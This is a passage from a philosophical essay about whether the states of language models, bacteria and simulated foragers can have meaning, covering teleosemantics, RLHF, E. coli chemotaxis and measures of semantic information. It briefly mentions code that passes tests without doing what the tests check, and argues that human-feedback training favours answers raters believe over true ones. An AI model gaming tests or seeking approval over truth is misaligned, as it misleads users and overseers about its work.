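A language model's first stage of training rewards it for predicting the next token in existing text. If an old article says that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the model gets credit for predicting "Moon", although the claim is false. Training on that article therefore favours states that help the model predict what people write, whether or not it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that predicting tokens is not by itself a function that involves the world.

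They suggest, more tentatively, that training can give a state such a function in games. A state that matched the discs on the board helped Othello-GPT predict legal moves, so training kept it. That would give the state the function of matching the board, which would explain why the network is wrong about the board after an edit, a question the editing experiments left open.

Networks trained on Othello raise the same problem as the frog. Vafa and colleagues found signs that these networks confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. Training rewarded the networks for the moves they listed, so the function of their internal states could be to match the discs or only to match whatever affects the next move. Confusing two such boards is an error only if the function is to match the discs.

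Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that a few examples in a prompt, such as the colour names given to GPT-3, could briefly give a model's states functions of this kind. This is less convincing, because the prompt does not change the model's adjustable numbers. They cite research that treats learning from a prompt as equivalent to a temporary round of training, but its effects do not last beyond the conversation.

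### Does human feedback select for truth or approval?

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument relies on a later stage of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a language model's answers to each of a set of prompts by standards that usually include truthfulness, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Since a truthful answer has to match the world, Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this training gives the language model the function of producing true statements. When it produces a false one, it fails at that function and so misrepresents the world. They add that it need not be right often, just as an animal's alarm state can be about predators even if it is usually a false alarm.

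But raters can reward only what they believe to be true. Suppose they compare a true answer with a false one 100 times and prefer the true one 90 times. A model that always gave the true answer would win 90 comparisons, while one that always gave the answer the raters believed would win all 100. The training therefore favours belief where it differs from truth. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that the first stage of training produces states that represent which words occur together, and that tuning then redirects those states towards human beliefs.

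Millikan's approach seems to support that conclusion. Frogs benefited from snapping only when there was food, and a model benefits from an answer only when raters approve of it or seem likely to, so truth helps when it leads to approval. A defender can reply that raters often approved an answer because they had looked it up and found it correct, so the states that produced it lasted partly because they matched the world. This reply works well for questions that raters can check easily, such as the capital of France, but poorly for questions on which most raters are mistaken.

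Even if tuning selects only for approval, the model's states could still be about more than text. Their content could be what people believe about uranium, which is also a fact about the world, though they would not be directly about uranium. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a model's content may not match human concepts at all.

Developers can also use standards that don't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a program can check whether code passes its tests, though METR's results show that code can pass tests without doing what the tests were meant to check. Some newer robots learn from whether their movements succeed, so training keeps states that help the robot grasp the cup.

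On this view, having a camera or a body is not enough to give a system's states meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, a system that learned to match pictures with captions. They think its states are not about the things in the pictures, because its training never tested it against the world. They are also doubtful about SayCan, a robot whose language model breaks an instruction like "bring me an apple" into steps. The language model did not learn from whether the robot fetched the apple, so the robot's body added nothing to what the model's states were about.

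### Content from someone else's standard

If this argument works, a system can have content without having anything at stake. KataGo's training adjusted its estimate of its chance of winning towards the actual results of games, which gives the estimate the function of matching those results. When KataGo put that chance above 99% just before losing a ring of stones, it was therefore wrong about the game. Its designers had decided what counted as winning, and losing did it no harm. On this view, content doesn't require self-maintenance, although other philosophers derive functions from how a system currently maintains itself.

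Coelho Mollo and Millière are not entirely consistent about selection. In their post they define it as keeping a state because the information it carries "helped the system's persistence and/or reproduction". When they discuss fine-tuning, however, they refer to the persistence of the state rather than the system. A model could improve its answers in training without becoming any more likely to survive. Their argument therefore needs a weaker definition, requiring only that training keep the state because of the information it carries.

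Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, asked how a language model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, since people tune both until they are satisfied with the results. If people judge the results, the content might seem to be theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that the selection behind the most basic kind of content must not involve anyone's intentions, because otherwise the theory would explain meaning by assuming it.

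Dog breeding suggests that selection can give states meaning even when the people doing the selecting have intentions. Breeders kept the pointers that were good at finding birds, but a pointer that freezes in front of an empty bush is wrong about the bush whether or not anyone is watching. Similarly, raters score answers and do not assign meanings to vectors. The rule against intentions matters for explaining how meaning first arose, and people already had thoughts by the time anyone built a language model. This answer implies that Kryszak's controller may have some content too, which is less absurd than it sounds because having content in this sense does not require understanding anything.

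*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the question of what the vector grounding argument achieves if it doesn't show that models understand language. The argument would show that their states can be mistaken, which correlation could not show. Semantic competence would need further evidence, since a system can have a state about uranium and still use the word "uranium" badly.

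### A duplicate with no history

A well-known objection to teleosemantics comes from a 1987 example by Donald Davidson. A chance collision of particles produces an exact physical copy of Davidson, known as Swampman. Swampman talks as Davidson would, and no one can tell them apart. But no process of selection or learning produced him, so according to teleosemantics his states have no functions and are not about anything. Many people find that conclusion impossible to believe.

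The same would be true of a network. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the adjustable numbers of a trained language model, the resulting network would answer every question as the trained model does, but its states would have no content. A copy of the trained model's file would be different, because its numbers would still come from training.

To try to weaken the intuition, Dretske imagines that a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old Tercel, identical except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. No one made the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we might call it broken. Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about Swampman don't show what content is, just as looking and tasting like water wouldn't make a liquid water if it had a different chemical composition. Whether they are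 right depends on how well the theory explains real creatures.

Fodor objected that science should classify things by what they can do, and Swampman can do whatever Davidson can. For organs, this has the strange result that a failed kidney would not count as a kidney, while Swampman's would. Still, the example does show a limit to the theory. History can explain why a state is there and what would count as a malfunction, but two systems with the same states will behave the same way whatever their histories. Swampman's lack of functions would also be temporary if learning can give states functions, because he would start to acquire them as soon as he learned something.

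### Does the past matter more than the present?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency and non-equilibrium statistical physics*, reject teleosemantics for their purposes because it makes meaning depend on the past. They want a theory based only on how a system and its environment interact now. They also object that teleosemantics applies only to things that undergo natural selection, which leaves its application to artificial organisms unclear. Theories that also let learning give states meaning largely avoid this second objection, at least for systems that learn.

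The complaint about the past is harder to answer, because the past can be a poor guide to what a state does today. Penguins' flippers descend from wings, but they are no longer for flying. Some defenders of teleosemantics therefore let only recent selection determine a function. This helps with flippers, but not when conditions change within one animal's life. If someone moves a frog to a pond where every small, dark, moving thing is a poisonous beetle, then on Millikan's theory the frog's state still means food, so every snap is an error. That seems right, and a theory that ignored the past would need another reason to call it an error. But the beetles are bad for the frog because they can kill it now, not because of its history.

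## The bacterium in a sugar gradient: meaning from staying alive

If poisonous beetles are bad for a frog because they can kill it now, the frog's need to stay alive may set a standard that doesn't depend on its ancestors. Philosophers and biologists who take this view often explain it using the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swimming towards sugar. They hope to show that sugar has significance for the bacterium, meaning that it is good for the bacterium by its own standard.

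### Running and tumbling

*E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. The cell "runs" in a roughly straight line when they turn counterclockwise, and "tumbles" to face a roughly random direction when they turn clockwise. It finds sugar by changing how often it tumbles, which is a form of chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010, *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*). A chemical pathway inside the cell compares the current sugar concentration with the recent one. If the concentration is rising, the cell keeps running. Otherwise, it tumbles and sets off in another direction.

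Suppose a cell can only move left or right along a line and picks a direction at random after each tumble. If its runs towards the sugar last two seconds on average and its runs away last one, then for every three seconds of swimming, it gets closer to the sugar by the distance it swims in one second. On average, it drifts towards the sugar at a third of its swimming speed, even though half its runs go away from it.

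According to the University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis*, the bacterium swims towards sugars such as glucose and galactose and away from potentially harmful chemicals such as alcohols. The swimming alone doesn't show that sugar matters to the cell, because an engineer could build a toy that finds a lamp by running and tumbling, and nobody would think the light was good for the toy.

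### What makes sugar food

The biologist Francisco Varela argued that sugar is food only in relation to a metabolism. A sugar molecule would have the same mass and shape if no cells existed, but it is food only for a cell that can use it to stay alive. Whether a given sugar is food for a cell is still a matter of fact, since a biologist can measure whether the cell grows on it. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about water in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. For a tiny paramecium, water is a thick syrup to drill through, while a porpoise hardly notices the thickness and has to deal with the flow.

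Petrol, too, is fuel only in relation to an engine, yet petrol doesn't matter to a car. Varela's claim therefore needs something that a cell has and a car lacks. His answer was autopoiesis, which he developed with Humberto Maturana. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) defines an autopoietic system as one that produces and maintains itself by continuously making and assembling its own parts. A cell's metabolism makes proteins and fats, which assemble into enzymes and membranes, and the membranes let in the nutrients that metabolism needs. Sugar therefore helps to build the enzymes that break it down. Petrol moves a car's pistons but doesn't make them, so the car stays intact when the tank is empty.

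A cell is also precarious, which means that it would fall apart if its own activity stopped. An active cell has to keep replacing worn-out proteins and pumping substances across its membrane, and it dies if it runs out of energy for long enough. A salt crystal can also grow out of its surroundings, but it can then last for a century without any such activity. Failure therefore has consequences for the cell itself, whereas KataGo was the same program after each of its defeats.

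Autopoiesis and precariousness don't explain how one state of a living system can be worse than another, because a cell with a minute's supply of energy and a cell with a day's supply are both producing themselves. In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo proposed adding adaptivity, a system's capacity to regulate itself and its interactions with its surroundings according to whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of its viability. An adaptive cell that is running short of energy responds before it dies. On this account, sugar has significance for a cell partly because the cell's behaviour depends on how well it is doing.

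*E. coli*'s swimming doesn't obviously meet this condition. The cell compares sugar concentrations outside it, and a cell could do that without registering whether the sugar benefited it.

### Does the cell respond to sugar or to being fed?

The biologist Julius Adler tested this in 1969 and found that *E. coli* was not attracted to some chemicals it used heavily as food, but was attracted to others it couldn't use at all. Some mutants still swam towards a sugar they could no longer use, while others no longer swam towards a sugar they could use. Adler concluded that a chemical attracts the cell by acting on its receptors, regardless of the chemical's effect on metabolism. If this explanation is complete, the cell's needs explain why it has receptors but do not influence its swimming from moment to moment.

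Later experiments suggested that metabolism can affect where bacteria swim. Egbert and colleagues describe another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, that ignores chemicals resembling its food if it can't use them. When researchers blocked its use of one food, it stopped swimming towards that food but still swam towards others. *E. coli* is also attracted to oxygen only if it can use it. Adler had found no attraction to glycerol, which *E. coli* eats, but a team in 1997 found attraction at similar concentrations. *E. coli* may therefore have two ways of finding food, one of which depends on its metabolism.

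Egbert and colleagues then built a simulation to see how much a cell could do if it had no receptors and its metabolism alone controlled its swimming. They reduced metabolism to one overall reaction:

material + energy source → catalyst + waste

The catalyst speeds up the reaction that makes it. It also breaks down steadily, so it disappears if supplies run out. The simulated cell's chance of tumbling at any moment is proportional to the amount of catalyst it contains. A well-fed cell tumbles so often that it stays where it is, while a hungry one wanders at random until it reaches somewhere it can feed. This is cruder than *E. coli*'s usual method, because the cell never compares the present with the past. The researchers placed 100 cells at a time in a square containing different chemicals.

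| What the square contained | What the simulated cells did |
|---|---|
| One source of food | Gathered around it |
| The same source, with another food spread evenly everywhere | Mostly stayed where they were |
| Two foods in different corners, then a chemical that made one of them unusable | Left that corner and stayed in the other |
| Food everywhere, then a patch of poison | Moved away from the poison |
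| Food on the right that was useless without an ingredient found on the left | Gathered on the right only after passing through the left |
| Two ingredients that increased in different directions, and a poison | Gathered where the combined effect kept their metabolism going |

A fixed link between a food sensor and the flagella would also have brought the cells to a single source of food. But it would have kept them in the corner where the food had become unusable, and it would have needed a separate sensor for the poison. Egbert and colleagues also imagine two chemicals that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. A cell controlled by its metabolism would respond correctly to both the mixture and the separate chemicals, even if none of its ancestors had met them. Their paper *Behavioral metabolution* describes this as an evaluation, from within the cell, of a new situation.

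Egbert and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation is only a proof of concept. They set the reaction energies by hand to produce the effects they were interested in, and they did not study how much the results depended on those settings. They note that fumarate, a real product of metabolism, might play the catalyst's role. It acts directly on the switch that controls *E. coli*'s flagella and makes tumbling more likely, but nobody had tested whether cells use it to find food.

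Swimming also uses no energy in the simulation. A cell with no catalyst left would never tumble, so it would keep swimming in a straight line until it hit a wall, even though its metabolism had stopped. Only the simulated chemistry is precarious, and the swimming doesn't depend on it. The results show that a metabolism can guide a cell to food without receptors, but not that the simulated cells had anything at stake.

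In a later model, described in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Egbert (2013) found situations in which responding only to metabolism fails to prolong survival, and others in which responding only to the environment fails. A simple switch between the two was enough to combine them. This makes sense because receptors can respond to traces of food too faint to live on, while metabolism reflects whether the food is sustaining the cell.

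### An attractant that does not feed

If a cell has a standard of its own, it should be able to go wrong by that standard. Affifi (2016), in *The Semiosis of "Side Effects" in Genetic Interventions*, gives the example of *E. coli* swimming towards an artificial sweetener that it mistakes for food, but he cites a discussion by the philosopher Frederik Stjernfelt, not an experiment. A better-documented example is D-fucose, which is the sugar galactose with one oxygen atom missing. *E. coli* can't live on it, yet Adler, Hazelbauer and Dahl (1973), in *Chemotaxis Toward Sugars in Escherichia coli*, found it to be among the most effective attractants they tested.

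A cell that climbs a gradient of D-fucose uses energy and gets none back. We can say this is bad for the cell without knowing anything about its ancestors, whereas a teleosemantic account would depend on their history. It is harder to say what the cell is wrong *about*, because its receptor responded normally to a molecule that fits it. The cell's need for energy explains why D-fucose is useless to it, but not why any of its states should mean "food" rather than "something shaped like galactose". So even if sugar has significance for the cell, it doesn't follow that the cell's states have content.

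Researchers in biosemiotics, who study life as a process of making and reading signs, try to close this gap with an idea from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. He held that a sign stands for an object by producing an effect, which he called the interpretant, in something that interprets the sign. When galactose binds to the cell's receptor, the binding is the sign, food is the object and the longer run is the interpretant. With D-fucose, the sign and the interpretant occur but there is no food, so the sign misleads the cell.

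This describes the error well, but it also fits a thermostat. The bent metal strip could be the sign, the cold room the object and the heating the interpretant. Peirce did require more than a chain of causes. In a definition quoted in *Biosemiotics, code biology, and operational interpretation* (Zhou, 2025), he says the interpretant must come to stand in the same relation to the object as the sign does. The bacterium's longer run would then have to be a response to food as well as an effect of the binding, and we are trying to find out whether it is.

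Even researchers who agree that meaning exists in cells disagree about whether cells interpret. According to Zhou, Marcello Barbieri resigned as editor of the journal *Biosemiotics* in 2012 and founded a rival field with eleven colleagues. Barbieri thinks that single cells follow codes, fixed rules connecting one set of molecules with another, and don't interpret anything. Zhou adds that biosemiotics uses "meaning" both for representing something and for having value to an organism, and treats the two as aspects of one process. D-fucose is a reason to distinguish them, because a biologist can easily show that it has no value for the cell without learning what, if anything, the cell represents.

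Affifi counts learning, in which a sign comes to mean something different, as evidence of interpretation, and an experiment could look for it in bacteria. If cells that had gained nothing from D-fucose stopped swimming towards it but kept swimming towards galactose, that would suggest that their runs had been about food. The experimenters would have to rule out ordinary sensory adaptation, because receptors also adjust to a steady level of real food.

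### Symbols that build their own readers

The physicist Howard Pattee looked for meaning in the cell's genes instead of its swimming. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, borrow his idea of semantic closure, in which symbols help build the machinery that reads them. When a cell makes a protein, certain enzymes determine which amino acid goes with which triplet of genetic letters. These enzymes are themselves proteins, so the cell has to read genes to make the enzymes it needs to read genes.

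Semantic closure is a good reply to the claim that symbols exist only for an outside observer. Relabelling a logic gate doesn't affect the gate. But if a cell began to pair triplets with different amino acids, nearly all its new proteins would come out wrong, including the enzymes that do the pairing, and it would probably die. The way the cell reads its genes therefore affects the cell, whether or not anyone observes it. A compiler, which translates programs into machine code, comes close to this in one respect because it can translate its own source text, but it can't make the chip it runs on.

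However, semantic closure concerns how the cell reads triplets. It gives the genes a role in building the galactose receptor, but it doesn't determine whether the receptor's signal means food or a molecule of a certain shape.

### Goals that nobody assigned

Jaeger and colleagues use the cell's self-production to draw a general contrast between organisms and algorithms. Together with Jaeger's earlier paper, their argument goes roughly as follows:

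1. An organism has to keep making itself or it will cease to exist.
2. It therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive, and whatever keeps it alive is right by its own standard.
3. A feature of a situation is relevant to a system only if it helps or hinders the system's own goals.
4. An algorithm's goals come from outside, because people supply its instructions, objective, data and computing environment.
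5. So nothing is relevant to an algorithm.

Jaeger applies the fourth step even to language models that learn without labelled examples, since people still gave them the task of completing text. But children's goals can be their own even when they come from parents. Jaeger could fairly reply that children have needs before anyone teaches them, and that they adopt new goals partly because of those needs. The objection to an algorithm would then be that it has no needs underlying its assigned goals, and it would matter much less that people assigned those goals.

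Jaeger's argument also supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. If it works, nothing has significance for an algorithm, but the algorithm's internal states could still track the world or be wrong about it. The Othello network's states mirrored the board even though the network had no needs. Jaeger also claims that algorithms can't deal with ambiguity, and that "there are no double-entendres in a purely syntactic construct." But chatbots now routinely explain puns. He could call that mimicry, but then his claim no longer implies that chatbots will fail at any task.

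Jaeger and colleagues also argue that organisms face ill-defined problems and algorithms don't. An organism lives in what they call a large world, where clues are scarce and misleading and nobody has listed the options, so it has to work out what is relevant before it can apply any rule. An algorithm starts in a small world where its programmers have already defined everything. Egbert's simulated cells moved away from a poison without any rule about poisons, but they aren't a counterexample, because the researchers had written the poison and its reactions into the program and left nothing in that world undefined. Jaeger and colleagues also warn against confusing a simulation of a process with the process itself. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that no algorithm could pick out what is relevant in the real world.

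### Why should survival be the standard?

Many things persist without anyone thinking that persistence is good for them. López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurrent behaviour, so persistence alone is too weak a test. Requiring self-maintenance may not exclude the flame either. Egbert and colleagues characterise metabolism by a flow of matter, a flow of energy and an organisation that disappears without supplies. A candle flame arguably has all three, and its heat melts the wax that feeds it.

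Adaptivity is the best reason to treat the cell differently from a candle flame. A hungry cell can change what it does, while the flame burns the same way whether it has an hour of wax left or a minute. Unlike the flame, which didn't make its wick, the cell also makes the enzymes and membranes that keep its chemistry going.

A critic can accept all this and still ask why dying should be *bad* for the cell, rather than just something it tends to avoid. Defenders can answer that survival isn't an arbitrary standard, because the cell must survive to meet any other standard and its parts exist only because they keep one another going. In this limited sense, sugar is good for a bacterium, much as rain is good for a plant. This doesn't imply that the bacterium minds starving.

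Meaning in human life is harder to explain by survival. Someone can care about prime numbers, which have nothing to do with staying alive, and a hunger striker can refuse food for a cause, seeing a meal perhaps as surrender. In a footnote, Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by inclusive fitness, meaning that the organism's death helps its relatives or offspring. He treats suicide as a curious exception and says that overcoming the instinct to survive takes considerable effort.

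Neither answer is enough. Inclusive fitness replaces the organism's survival with the spread of its genes, a standard that the organism's self-maintenance doesn't provide. The effort that suicide takes shows that the survival instinct is strong, but it doesn't explain where the opposing standard came from. Jaeger and colleagues more carefully say that self-manufacture provides only a "lower bound" for norms. On that reading, staying alive explains the simplest kind of significance, and other kinds need their own explanation.

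Di Paolo and others suggest that habits and social practices, like organisms, maintain themselves, since each performance makes the next more likely, and that such patterns have norms of their own. A hunger striker could then be maintaining a political identity while harming the body. This would allow for norms that go well beyond survival, but it would also make it harder to exclude machines. If a pattern of behaviour can generate norms without producing living matter, it is less clear why only organisms could have them. Addictions also maintain themselves, yet we don't usually think something is good just because it feeds an addiction.

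### Did evolution set the standard?

*E. coli* has a receptor for galactose because natural selection favoured cells that had one, just as KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning because training favoured networks that did so accurately. If the designers' choice of reward makes winning their standard rather than KataGo's, then perhaps survival is evolution's standard rather than the bacterium's.

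van Hateren (2015), in *The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena*, comes close to accepting this. He proposes that every organism contains some process that roughly estimates its fitness, which he defines as its expected rate of reproduction. When the estimate is low, the organism varies its behaviour a lot, and when it is high, the organism mostly carries on as before. A bacterium would lower its estimate if it sensed a lack of nutrients or an attack by amoebae. In Peirce's terms, the estimate is the sign and the true fitness is the object. This allows for error, since D-fucose might raise a cell's estimate while its real prospects got worse. But the standard is now reproduction, and an organism can reproduce successfully in a way that kills it.

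Zhou reports a reply from García-Valdecasas and Deacon, who argue that natural selection is a statistical pattern in populations and does not physically keep an organism going. Selection can act only on things that already maintain and reproduce themselves, so it can't be the source of their need to do so. This argument is convincing for the need for energy, which every cell has because of how it works now, but less convincing for the galactose receptor, whose presence we can't explain without selection. The need seems to come from the cell itself, although evolution supplied many of the means of meeting it.

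KataGo would run just as well with its reward reversed, but a bacterium that swam away from sugar would starve if it had no other food. A designer can give a program almost any goal, whereas evolution couldn't have produced a lineage of bacteria for which starvation was a success. A starving cell also dies without anyone deciding that it should, while a program that performs badly disappears only if someone chooses to delete it.

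### Is there a line between organisms and machines?

Jaeger and colleagues say that self-manufacture sharply separates living from non-living things. The biologist Michael Levin disagrees. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he asks how such a line would classify a cyborg that was half human cells and half circuitry. He also asks when chemistry becomes a purposeful mind as an embryo slowly grows. If evolution produced minds by trial and error, he sees no reason why engineers couldn't produce them in other materials by combining trial and error with rational design.

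A blurred boundary can still have clear cases on either side. *E. coli* and a chess program could be clear cases even if a cyborg isn't. But the boundary seems blurred even for bacteria. Laboratories keep *E. coli* in freezers for years, and while frozen it is about as inactive as a program saved on a disk. López-Díaz and Gershenson take a middle position. They think an organism's purposes come from within it, but they treat this as one feature among several, not as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine.

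Levin has a more radical reason for rejecting the line. He thinks the labels "machine" and "agent" describe which tools are useful for dealing with a system, such as rewiring or training, and not what the system really is. This would soften the contrast between cells and computers, but only by giving up the question of whether anything is good or bad for a system by its own standard. No one can therefore use this part of his view to show that a machine could have a real stake in what happens.

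Levin's point about engineering doesn't have that problem, and he and Jaeger are closer on it than their titles suggest. Levin largely agrees that the machines built so far are nothing like life, though he expects that to change soon. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will be in a biological laboratory. He thinks ordinary computers are unsuitable because they keep software separate from hardware. A program can survive its computer's breakdown by moving to a new one. A machine that had to make and repair its own parts, and fell apart if it failed to do so, would be in the same position as the bacterium, even if an engineer had built the first one.

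## The forager and its food: measuring which information matters to survival

A bacterium's state depends on many features of the water around it, but most of them don't affect whether it survives. In 2018 Kolchinsky and Wolpert proposed a way to measure, in bits, the information that does affect survival. They call this semantic information and define it as the information a physical system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to continue existing. The definition covers any physical system, including rocks and computers as well as cells. If it works, we could use it to test whether an input has significance for a system without first deciding whether the system is alive.

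Economists and statisticians measure the value of information by how much it helps someone reach a goal. News of tomorrow's share prices, for instance, is worth what a trader could earn from it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert find such methods useful but object that a scientist has to supply the goal. Information that helps a system do well on a measure the scientist chose is meaningful to the scientist but may mean nothing to the system. The same objection applies to KataGo's reward for winning. Kolchinsky and Wolpert want to start instead from the fact that organisms keep themselves in existence, whether or not anyone is studying them.

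### Scrambling what a system knows

In the usual technical sense, a system has information about its environment when its state correlates with the environment's. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this syntactic information, because it takes no account of what the correlation is good for. If a system's state always matches which of eight equally likely surroundings it is in, it has log₂ 8, or 3 bits. To find out which bits help the system survive, a researcher follows these steps:

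1. Choose what counts as the system, what counts as its environment and how long to wait. For human beings, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a wait of somewhere between a tenth of a second and a century. The researcher also has to decide which starting combinations of system and environment are possible, and how likely each one is.
2. Let the time pass, then work out how widely the system's possible states have spread. The measure of spread is entropy, *S* = Σ *p* log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability of each state. This is also the average code length needed to record the state. Viability is −*S*, so it is highest when the system reliably ends up in one state.
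3. Go back to the start and scramble the information by pairing each system with a randomly chosen environment. The systems and the environments stay the same, and only the match between them disappears.
4. Wait again and compare. The fall in viability is the value of the information.
5. Try partial scrambles, which remove only some of the distinctions that the system can make. The smallest amount of information that leaves viability unchanged is the semantic information.

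Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the test with rocks, hurricanes and birds. If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks are no more likely to crumble within a year, so their correlation with their original fields did almost nothing to keep them intact. A hurricane is a harder case because it needs a constant flow of energy, which it gets from warm sea under cold air. But if someone could move it to another place with the same conditions, it would be in much the same state an hour later. A bird that remembers where it has hidden food around a forest would be more likely to starve within the year if someone moved it to a strange forest, because its memories would be useless there.

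The test therefore distinguishes the hurricane from the bird, which persistence alone doesn't do. However, the hurricane's result depends on which surroundings the researcher includes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider only the Caribbean in summer. If they had included the whole planet, scrambling would have put many hurricanes over deserts, where they would have died out, so the hurricane's correlation with warm water would have looked valuable.

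### A forager with three bits

Suppose a forager knows three things about its surroundings: whether food lies to its left or right, whether a nearby stone is dark or pale, and whether the wind is from the north or south. The two possibilities are equally likely in each case, so the forager has 3 bits of information. It goes where it thinks the food is, eats if it is right and starves if it is wrong. We can count being alive as one state and being dead as 1,024 equally likely states, since a body can fall apart in many ways.

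With the food bit, the forager always lives, so its entropy is 0. Without that bit, it guesses and lives half the time. Uncertainty about whether it is alive or dead then contributes 1 bit of entropy. If it is dead, it can be in any of the 1,024 states, which contributes another log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. It is dead half the time, so this adds 5 bits on average, for a total of 6 bits.

| What the forager still knows | Bits | Chance of living | Entropy afterwards | Viability |
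|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, stone and wind | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Food only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stone and wind | 2 | 1/2 | 6 | −6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1/2 | 6 | −6 |

The forager's 3 bits of information raise its viability by 6 bits. Only 1 of the 3 bits is semantic, because scrambling the other two doesn't change its viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the semantic fraction of a system's information its efficiency, which here is 1/3.

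The researcher's assumptions affect the value of the information differently from its amount. If the researcher assumed about a million ways of being dead (2²⁰) instead of 1,024, the information's value would be 11 bits, but the forager would still have just 1 bit of semantic information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert ran a similar model in which food is in one of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle, knows exactly where the food is and eats as soon as it is within one place of it. It therefore has log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information. But the agent can eat without moving if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it doesn't need to know which one. Treating those three places as one leaves about 1.37 bits of semantic information and an efficiency of about 0.6. Scrambling all of the agent's information lowers its viability by 22.1 bits over five time steps, a figure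 that depends mostly on their decision to give the dead state 100 bits of entropy.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also modeled an agent that moves away from the food. It has the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the value of that information is about −13.7 bits, because the agent would do better without it. They think such a case counts as misrepresentation on their theory, but their models suggest otherwise, because harm and error can each occur without the other. The agent that flees its food has perfectly accurate information about where the food is and is harmed by how it uses that information. In the first model, an agent that believed the food was one place to its left when it was one place to its right would be wrong but would still eat.

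They define the "semantic content" of a state as the probabilities of different surroundings given that state, once the useless correlations are removed. If a bird's memory state occurs with food under a certain oak 95% of the time, its content is a 95% chance of food there. That content allows for an empty hole, so the state isn't wrong when the bird finds one. This is the old difficulty that correlations are never wrong. The measure is more promising as an account of significance than of content.

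### Simulated foragers with faulty sensors

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents*, applied the test to a more realistic forager. It crosses a square at constant speed, burning fuel, and dies when the fuel runs out. Food appears at random places and decays. The forager turns towards food it detects within 4 units and picks up any food within 1 unit.

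Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor. The forager's heading missed the food by a random angle of up to 180° × η on either side, where η is a number between 0 and 1. The forager aims perfectly when η is 0 and sets off in a random direction when η is 1. Each detection gives it log₂(1/η) bits about where the food is. The researchers measured viability by average lifetime instead of entropy, and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

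Small amounts of noise made very little difference to how long the foragers lived. Beyond a threshold, their lifetimes fell sharply. Sowinski and colleagues worked out where the threshold should be from the forager's reach *r* and its sensing range *R*:

η = (1/π) arcsin(*r*/*R*)

With a reach of 1 and a range of 4, η is about 0.08, so the forager's aim can be off by up to 14.5° either way. A forager that aims 14.5° wide of food 4 units away will pass exactly 1 unit from it, just close enough to pick it up. With any more noise, it will sometimes miss. At the threshold, it gets about 3.64 bits from each detection. If its reach were 2 units, it could be off by 30° and would need only about 2.58 bits.

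The threshold stayed the same when the researchers changed the forager's speed, and when they replaced its straight-line search with three other strategies, such as wandering at random. It was also the same whether they measured average or median lifetime. The threshold is therefore unlikely to result from one particular set of choices.

The threshold marks the point where the forager begins to miss meals because it has lost information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition of semantic information is stricter, allowing no loss of viability. A forager with slightly noisy aim takes small detours, which could shorten its life by up to about 4%, according to Sowinski and colleagues' formula. Under the strict definition, the extra precision that avoids these detours would be semantic too.

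How much information helps a forager survive depends on its surroundings as well as on the forager itself. When food is plentiful enough for its speed, a forager with a completely random heading finds enough by accident to live almost indefinitely. Information about where the food is then adds little to its survival, even though its sensor is the same as when food is scarce.

Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, thought this forager too simple and tested a simulated bacterium that runs and tumbles. It can normally sense up to nine pieces of food close by, and it tumbles when the number falls. The researchers gradually lowered that limit and recorded how many bacteria were still alive after 200 time steps, ignoring losses of up to 10%. When food was scarcest, the bacteria needed to count only to three, but with two or three times as much food they needed to count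 to four. When food is plentiful, a bacterium that can't count past three senses "three" almost everywhere, so it can't tell in which direction the food is increasing.

*Exo-Daisy World* (2024) reports a similar plateau for daisies on a simulated planet. Past some point, extra correlation with the environment stops helping them. The paper doesn't claim a strict threshold, because the study did not include a full set of scrambles.

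### Who decides what counts as surviving?

Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist chooses the viability function. This looks like the fault they found in theories that start from a goal. Kolchinsky and other co-authors are less candid about this choice in two later papers. Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", meaning that it comes from within the system, and Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), in *The Physics of Life*, deny that it is imposed from outside.

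Kolchinsky and Wolpert originally defended viability as much less arbitrary than a goal. A viability function has to apply to every physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, and almost any goal requires its owner to go on existing. They also hope that researchers could eventually derive viability from how a system and its surroundings behave together. This defence works fairly well for living things. A biologist can choose between average lifetime and the share of cells still alive, but a starving bacterium is doing badly by either measure. The defence works less well for the simulated foragers, since the programmers also wrote the rule that a forager dies when its fuel runs out.

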